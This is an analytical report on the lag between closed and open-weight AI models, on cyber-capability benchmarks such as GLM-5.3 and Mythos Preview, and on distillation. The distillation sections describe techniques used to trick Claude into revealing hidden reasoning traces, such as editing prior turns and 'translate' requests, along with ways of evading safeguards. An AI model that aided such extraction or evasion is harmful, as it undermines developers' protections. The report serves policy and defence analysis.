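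The improvement went beyond coding, but knowledge remained a weakness. DeepLearning.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 34% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, well below other leading models. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), also expects the model to be narrower than its closed rivals. This would fit if practice builds skills more readily than it adds facts. Some of the gain may also come from longer work on each task, since the average cost per task on the Intelligence Index rose from $0.44 to $0.68.

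The rise in hacking ability bears on what OpenAI found, because poor general skill at long tasks had held gpt-oss back and Z.ai trained exactly that skill. Z.ai says that the hacking ability developed faster than expected and calls it "emergent", which is only partly right because the company had deliberately included security tasks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. But by DeepLearning.AI's account, Z.ai was mainly trying to make the model better at finding flaws, and it delayed the release of the weights because the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than intended. The two models differ in size and age, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points to a way that ordinary commercial training can produce a dangerous ability that a narrower and cheaper attempt could not.

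Whether this work counts as repurposing or creation depends on who does it. Z.ai was improving its own product in a way it intended, so the expense is part of the cost of creating GLM-5.3. However, the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public under a permissive licence, so another organisation could have started from them without paying for pretraining. For that organisation, the same work would have been expensive repurposing.

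Z.ai has not disclosed what the work cost, but some rough limits are possible. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion pretraining tokens for GLM-5, an earlier model of almost the same size. Pretraining it would have taken

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about $15 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. If the additional reinforcement learning took 30% as much computing, the highest share considered earlier for OpenAI's first reasoning models, it would have cost around $12 million at 10% utilisation. A very long run could have cost more.

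The company's accounts suggest an upper limit on the cost. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* (2026) puts research and development spending at $317 million for the first half of 2026. At that rate, Z.ai would have spent about $93 million on all its projects between the two releases. GLM-5.3 therefore probably added millions or tens of millions of dollars to the cost of GLM-5.2, unless much of the work began earlier. A government or a large company could pay that, and so could some smaller AI developers with patient investors. Z.ai itself lost $308 million in the same half-year. A lone attacker could not pay that much, and would also need the environments and the engineers.

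### Adapting a model for law and journalism

The same openness lets organisations build models for their own needs. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and news, adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B for work in law, tax and journalism. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents the result as a path to "sovereign AI", meaning an organisation's ability to build, run and govern its own AI.

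The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The whole project, including staff, experiments and payments to legal and other experts, cost about $40 million, roughly 90 times as much. Counting only the final run understates the cost of serious repurposing, just as it does the cost of creating a model. Most of the money went to research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and never used more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once.

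Across 24 tests, the average score rose from 73.0 for Qwen3.5 to 78.5 for the new model, Thomson-1.0-Large, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of legal work by AI agents, the score rose from 70.6 to 85.7. Chen and colleagues compare the overall improvement to up to seven months of progress by the leading companies.

The individual scores show a smaller gain in general ability than the average suggests. Just over half of the rise in the average comes from the tests of political neutrality, which went from 51.5 to 97.3, and work with long documents, which went from 53.0 to 75.3. Greater neutrality, much like the removal of refusals, is a change in what the model tends to say. General reasoning rose by less than two points, mathematics fell by about one, and coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Thomson Reuters got a much better legal assistant, but not the broad gain in long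 technical work that Z.ai achieved.

Thomson's private data also helped. In a blind comparison covering more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred the Thomson system overall to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. It did clearly better on legal questions, where it could search licensed databases while the others had the open web. Results on general questions were mixed. This is a harmless example of an asset gain, and the competing AI developers could not easily reproduce it.

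Chen and colleagues believe that many other institutions could follow the same method. A government might use it to adapt a model to its laws and public services, and run the model on its own machines so that no foreign company could withdraw it. Adapting a model to a language the base model handles poorly would be harder, because it requires adding knowledge. Thomson's multilingual score rose by less than a point.

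An organisation that depends on Alibaba's weights can neither choose nor inspect the data they were trained on, so critics can fairly ask how sovereign it is. Chen and colleagues answer that independence is a matter of degree, that few institutions could afford to train a model from scratch, and that an institution can build each new version on the last one it made. They also think that more pretraining no longer brings large improvements. If they are right, Thomson Reuters could keep improving its copy even if Alibaba never published another model. Otherwise, it would eventually need newer weights from somebody else or a pretraining budget of its own.

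## How long does a frontier capability take to reach models anyone can download?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimate depends heavily on which tests are used, and for one model it ranged from one month to six. Models small enough for a home computer are roughly a year behind.

### Two meanings of lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and look up when a closed model first reached that score. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months. This lag is backward-looking because it compares a new open-weight model with earlier closed models.

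People preparing to defend against misuse need to know the forward-looking lag, which is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed model. Nobody can measure it until the match happens. It equals the backward-looking lag, which is the time since closed models were at today's open-weight level, if open and closed models improve at the same steady rate. Otherwise the two lags can differ widely. Suppose open-weight models are eight points behind on some scale and gain one point a month, while closed models gain two. Closed models were at the current open-weight level four months ago, but open-weight models will need eight months to reach the current closed level.

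The lag is also hard to measure because an open-weight model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 from August 2025 scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind the weaker model and five months behind the stronger one. Analysts can also fit smooth trend lines to the scores and measure the distance between the lines, but this hides sudden jumps.

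### General ability

The three-month average mentioned earlier comes from this index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch AI looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare models that were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

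Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of three months and 7 points on an index of benchmark scores. From January to May 2026, the average gap was four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day of the later period, Epoch AI measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many recalculations of the index, each using a random sample of the benchmark scores.

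This rule is lenient toward open-weight models, because the less certain a model's score is, the more easily it can come out ahead of a stronger rival 5% of the time. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The increase from three months to four may not mean much, because the second average covers only five months and a handful of leading models. Scores on the index also change as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 in the October 2025 data to 147 in the May 2026 data.

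The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported longer lags. In May, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

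CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the model was working properly. Such checks matter because companies that host open-weight models sometimes introduce subtle errors, which lower the scores and make the lag look longer.

CAISI's results, in percent, vary widely between tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
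|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software; public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions; public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics; public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Every model gets nearly all the mathematics questions right, so those scores are of little use for measuring a lag. GLM-5.2 was within six points of GPT-5.5 on the public software test, but on the private one it got little more than half of GPT-5.5's score. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

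### Public and private tests

Training on public benchmarks could explain the difference. Developers can do this by accident, because the questions are in their data, or by training models on similar tasks until the score rises. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more of this. PortBench could also be a harder test, which would separate strong models from weaker ones even if nobody had trained on the public benchmark.

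A comparison covering 17 benchmarks makes the first explanation more likely. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were about 8 to 10 months behind closed models on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The comparison used about 110 measurements of the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a target score, with the targets on each benchmark usually set five percentage points apart. The lag on both kinds of benchmark was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

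These figures may overstate the lag. Researchers often test open-weight models through outside hosts to keep private questions from the developer, so hosting errors could account for part of the longer lag. Some of the supposedly private tests were also partly exposed to closed developers, which may have helped their models reach the targets early. But the lag could be even longer for work outside benchmarks, because every developer trains on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks can grade, and large closed developers get more feedback from customers doing other work.

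Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 study whose result falls between the public and private estimates. Models had to reason about furniture assembly from 60 photographs of three IKEA builds, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. The best scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month delay made a large difference.

### The argument over Kimi K3

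Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, showed how much the choice of benchmark matters. The company announced it on 16 July 2026, and it immediately beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of website design. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that China had caught up.

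Estimates of the lag depend on the index used, even for the same model in the same month. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On Epoch AI's index, a preliminary score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six months using trend lines.

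According to scaling01, Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 considers the index a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no tests of hacking, biology or very long documents. Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

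The longer estimate is a better guide to when a broad range of frontier abilities will spread. The shorter one is still useful to companies that want a cheap coding assistant and to anyone worried about misuse that mainly requires coding. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was six months behind the frontier, and at least four. By this estimate, the lag had shortened, but progress each month was faster than before, so the difference in ability can grow even as the lag in months shrinks.

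### Short tasks and long attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

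AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at every level of difficulty, although only 8 of the 70 tasks were at the expert level.

The second kind of test simulates an attack on an entire network. In one called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

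Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete 32 steps in a row on about 52% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will do so on only 19%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two models. Another explanation, from Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. AISI is more cautious because it has few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or planning ability.

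AISI may also have underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. An attacker might write better instructions, build a scaffold or fine-tune the model. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Claude run. Extra attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but they could help a lot if it fails at random. The lag might therefore be shorter when measured at equal cost than at equal numbers of attempts.

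Kimi K3 got further in the simulated network than GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 on average. The best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. It did worse at writing exploits, which are programs that attack through a software flaw. At the hardest level of the test, which required an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, Kimi K3 succeeded for none of 41 flaws, while the best closed models succeeded for 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI warned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete success would only show that a model could attack small, poorly protected systems.

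### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

Closed models had recently become much better at hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and restricted access to selected defenders. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match this improvement.

In July, scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated general ability, a score of 161 on Epoch AI's index. The overall Chinese trend suggested they would do so 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai were steeper and pointed to late December 2026, less than nine months after the announcement.

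In building exploits, a downloadable model caught up much sooner. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. By the end of September, less than six months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download the weights. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was a second model with strong exploit-building abilities.

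*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

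Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the similarity, since it competes with Z.ai and had defended restricting Mythos Preview by arguing that other models would soon catch up. Independent tests also found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model at hacking, but behind the frontier. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag was at the top of AISI's July range, even though GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Open-weight models can improve quickly without catching up if closed models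 improve just as fast.

The case also shows how a general index can make a particular danger seem further off than it is. The forecast for general ability may still turn out to be right, but defenders who relied on it would have expected several more months before an open-weight model could build exploits this well.

The measured lead also depends on the starting date. Anthropic employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Counting from then, the lead over Z.ai's announcement was 5.6 months instead of 4.2. Developers sometimes keep their best models private for much longer, for safety or commercial reasons, and those models never enter the indexes. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short for this reason. But the 4.2-month figure is more relevant to outside defenders, who could not use Mythos Preview while only Anthropic's staff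 had it.

Closed models have since moved further ahead on general ability. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its lead over GPT-6 Astra was as large as the average gap between open and closed models at the start of the year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Still, a jump this large could make the next forward-looking lag longer than the recent backward-looking ones.

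### From download to home computer

Being able to download a model is not the same as being able to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each one takes up only four bits of memory, a common form of compression, the weights alone need

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1,400 gigabytes,

which would fill the memory of about 58 high-end gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts it.

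Smaller models reach the same level later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Its index allows a rough update for 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. That is between the scores of OpenAI's o1 (142.8, released in December 2024) and o3 (147.3, released in April 2025), so the small model was about 10 to 14 months behind. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 17.5 gigabytes, which leaves some room on a 24-gigabyte card for the text it is processing.

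The uncertainty is large, since Qwen 3.5 Flash's error range runs from 141 to 151. Alibaba's hosted version may also perform better than a compressed copy on a home computer. Even so, the result is close to the earlier estimate of a year and gives no sign that the lag has shortened much.

If small models stay 10 to 14 months behind, a home computer could run one with Mythos Preview's general ability between February and June 2027. Small models could match its hacking ability sooner if a developer used the kind of targeted training that got Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to that level ahead of the general forecast. They could also take longer, because they can store fewer facts and a long attack gives an unreliable model many chances to fail.

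## Why do followers stay only months behind, and will that last?

Followers stay close to the frontier because training gets cheaper every year, ideas spread, and followers can train on the leaders' outputs and often release their own models sooner. If cheaper training and growing budgets were the only factors, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about a year behind. The measured lag is only four to eight months, and experts disagree about what explains the difference.

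### Cheaper training for the same result

Each year, chips do more arithmetic per dollar and developers find methods that need less arithmetic. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume yearly gains of 1.4-fold from hardware and 2.8-fold from better methods. Together, these gains would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance almost fourfold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $26 million next year and $6.5 million the year after.

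Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given level, and the performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money. A company that keeps spending $100 million can train a model next year that would have cost $390 million today. Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these investors should share information about their models and test them for new dangers, and that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

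A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a follower has to wait:

years to reach the leader's present level = log(compute gap) ÷ log(follower's yearly growth)

The compute gap is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's. To close a tenfold gap on a fixed budget, a follower that gains 3.9-fold a year from efficiency needs about 20 months. If its spending also grows 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, its total growth is about 9.4-fold a year and it needs 12 months. To catch up in six months at that rate, it would have to shrink the effective gap to about threefold by some other means. These figures are rough because ability doesn't depend on computing power alone and the growth rates come from different periods.

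The cost of using AI is falling even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost four hundredths of a cent a question, a 750-fold drop that was far faster than the average. These are the costs of running a model, so their fall mainly affects who can use a capability. But it also helps followers create models, since reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model over and over.

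### Copied ideas

A follower can save on research by copying what works. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Ho suggests that a breakthrough also spreads because everyone else then knows it can be done.

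In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance and its rivals then work out how to reproduce it. On their chosen tests, open-weight models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation of AI. But that pattern rests on only three cases and depends on which leading models are chosen. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests.

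Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would improve their own models in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't copy everything they need. The leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their weights and methods.

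### Distillation as a third route

Distillation falls between creating a model and repurposing one. The follower still needs a base model and computing power, but it gets some of the benefit of another company's research for the price of that company's model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

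The most valuable data are reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports a test by Anthropic. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. Anthropic shows customers only summaries, so distillers try to trick Claude into revealing the full traces. They also use Claude to invent practice tasks and to grade their own models' answers.

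According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese developers conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with unrelated traffic. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. MiniMax, one of the developers, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

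Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
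| Z.ai | None reported | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax works out to about 7,700 tokens per exchange. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, it collected more than a trillion tokens. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would total only 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. That campaign is therefore unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress.

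The methods had also become more elaborate. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another company told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages, and a third tried more than 12,000 requests to find which techniques worked. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it didn't need accounts for that part of its data.

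Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip sales to China, so it has reasons to stress the problem, but others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and harvest outputs. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. They also say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired this way.

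Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Data from GPT-5 could only have helped later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. The evidence of large campaigns still stands, but these problems make the advisory a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to each model.

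### How much distillation explains

Ho estimates that distillation lets a company reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computing power, but the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements also contributed. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does worse on some benchmarks. Savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

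Distillation also has limits. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on AIME, less than half the 32-billion-parameter version's score. Distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Ho concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it.

A saving of this size could still explain most of the measured lag. By the earlier formula, a company that starts with a tenfold gap and saves threefold is about six months behind instead of 12. The agencies could therefore be right that distillation is central to keeping followers close, even if Ho is right that it is too weak to put them ahead.

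Nathan Lambert wrote on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 that he didn't think distillation was the major factor. He credited Z.ai's skill at post-training, its ties to Tsinghua University, and its focus on fewer uses than OpenAI or Anthropic must serve. Chinese companies may also be buying many of the same practice environments as American companies, often from American data vendors. Copying a rival's answers doesn't give a company these environments or the machinery to run them at scale.

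Anthropic's September findings, published after Lambert wrote, weaken this argument somewhat. Anthropic found that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, provide solutions and grade its models' outputs. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai also built a set of hacking challenges and collected solutions from another American company's best model. Answers from a closed model can therefore help a company build its own reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM-5.3's improvement came from this.

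Lambert thinks followers stay close behind probably mostly because they release their models sooner after training. Z.ai likely releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for safety testing. Followers can use that time to keep improving. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Claude Fable to the public.

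With a delay like Anthropic's, a six-month lag between releases is almost ten months between finished models, much closer to the 12 months that the formula gives for cheaper training and growing budgets alone. Followers' quicker releases could explain much of the closeness that others attribute to distillation. Better protection against distillation won't help if followers are close mainly because leaders delay their releases.

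### Access to closed models as a control point

Access to closed models has some of the features of a strong control point. Only a few companies have models worth distilling, and they can see the requests that reach their servers. They can refuse customers, ban accounts and hide reasoning traces. None of this is possible once a strong model's weights are public, because anyone can then use it as a teacher in private.

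The companies have recently reported large improvements in their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the drop is in reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to detect.

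许 describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. New API accounts can't edit the conversation that came before the reasoning, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal it. A two-stage filter looks for extraction attempts and wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for many of the requests it blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

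OpenAI has taken similar steps. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning from distillers also hides it from customers, who pay for it and can use it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

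Better protection for reasoning may not be enough. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some defences that seem effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains the student further.

A bigger weakness is that distillers can switch to another model. Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model. When the safeguards got in the way, it moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, because its staff thought those had weaker protection. A distiller needs only one capable model with poor defences. The three agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud providers and resellers share information about suspicious activity. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, which could harm legitimate customers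 suspected by mistake.

Companies also lose money by enforcing the rules. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens' worth of requests from distillers, giving up what it called meaningful revenue. A competitor that ignores distillation keeps those customers.

Restricting a model to selected users protects it better from direct copying. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. But GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Other developers can reach the same ability through their own training or by distilling a different model.

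Even perfect protection against distillation would only delay the spread of a capability. If distillation accounts for a threefold saving, ending it would lengthen the lag from about six months to 12, and followers would keep the data they had already collected. The six extra months could still be very useful to defenders.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to fade even if they continue to spend far more than everyone else. Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word fragment. Lower is better, and loss depends on training compute roughly as follows:

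loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, meaning FLOP adjusted for better methods. The 1.7 is loss that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

Suppose two developers each start with a budget of $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so their effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. One also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, for total growth of 14-fold. The difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. By year ten it has fallen to 0.09, even though the richer developer is using more than 300,000 times as much computing power. After 20 years it is 0.01.

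The lag still keeps growing. With the same numbers, the poorer developer needs until about year 19 to match the model that the richer one had in year ten. The longer wait matters less, though, because the two developers' models perform almost equally well. A company whose budget also grows would catch up much sooner than this $1,000 developer.

Gundlach and colleagues also consider people who run models without training them. They assume that the size of model a person can run on a fixed budget grows at least ninefold a year, so these users would catch up even faster. Price data support this, since models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on a standard benchmark. The evidence on training is weaker, because the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing when the researchers used size as a rough stand-in for training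 compute.

The forecast depends on how well loss measures useful ability. Very little text requires arithmetic, for example, so a model could learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its average loss. Small differences also add up over many steps. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leaders' advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. In a contest between attackers and defenders, a slight advantage may be enough to win.

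The formula also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and artificial training data could change this, because a model can then learn skills that people never wrote down. Such training produced much of the progress in 2026, including all of the improvement in GLM-5.3.

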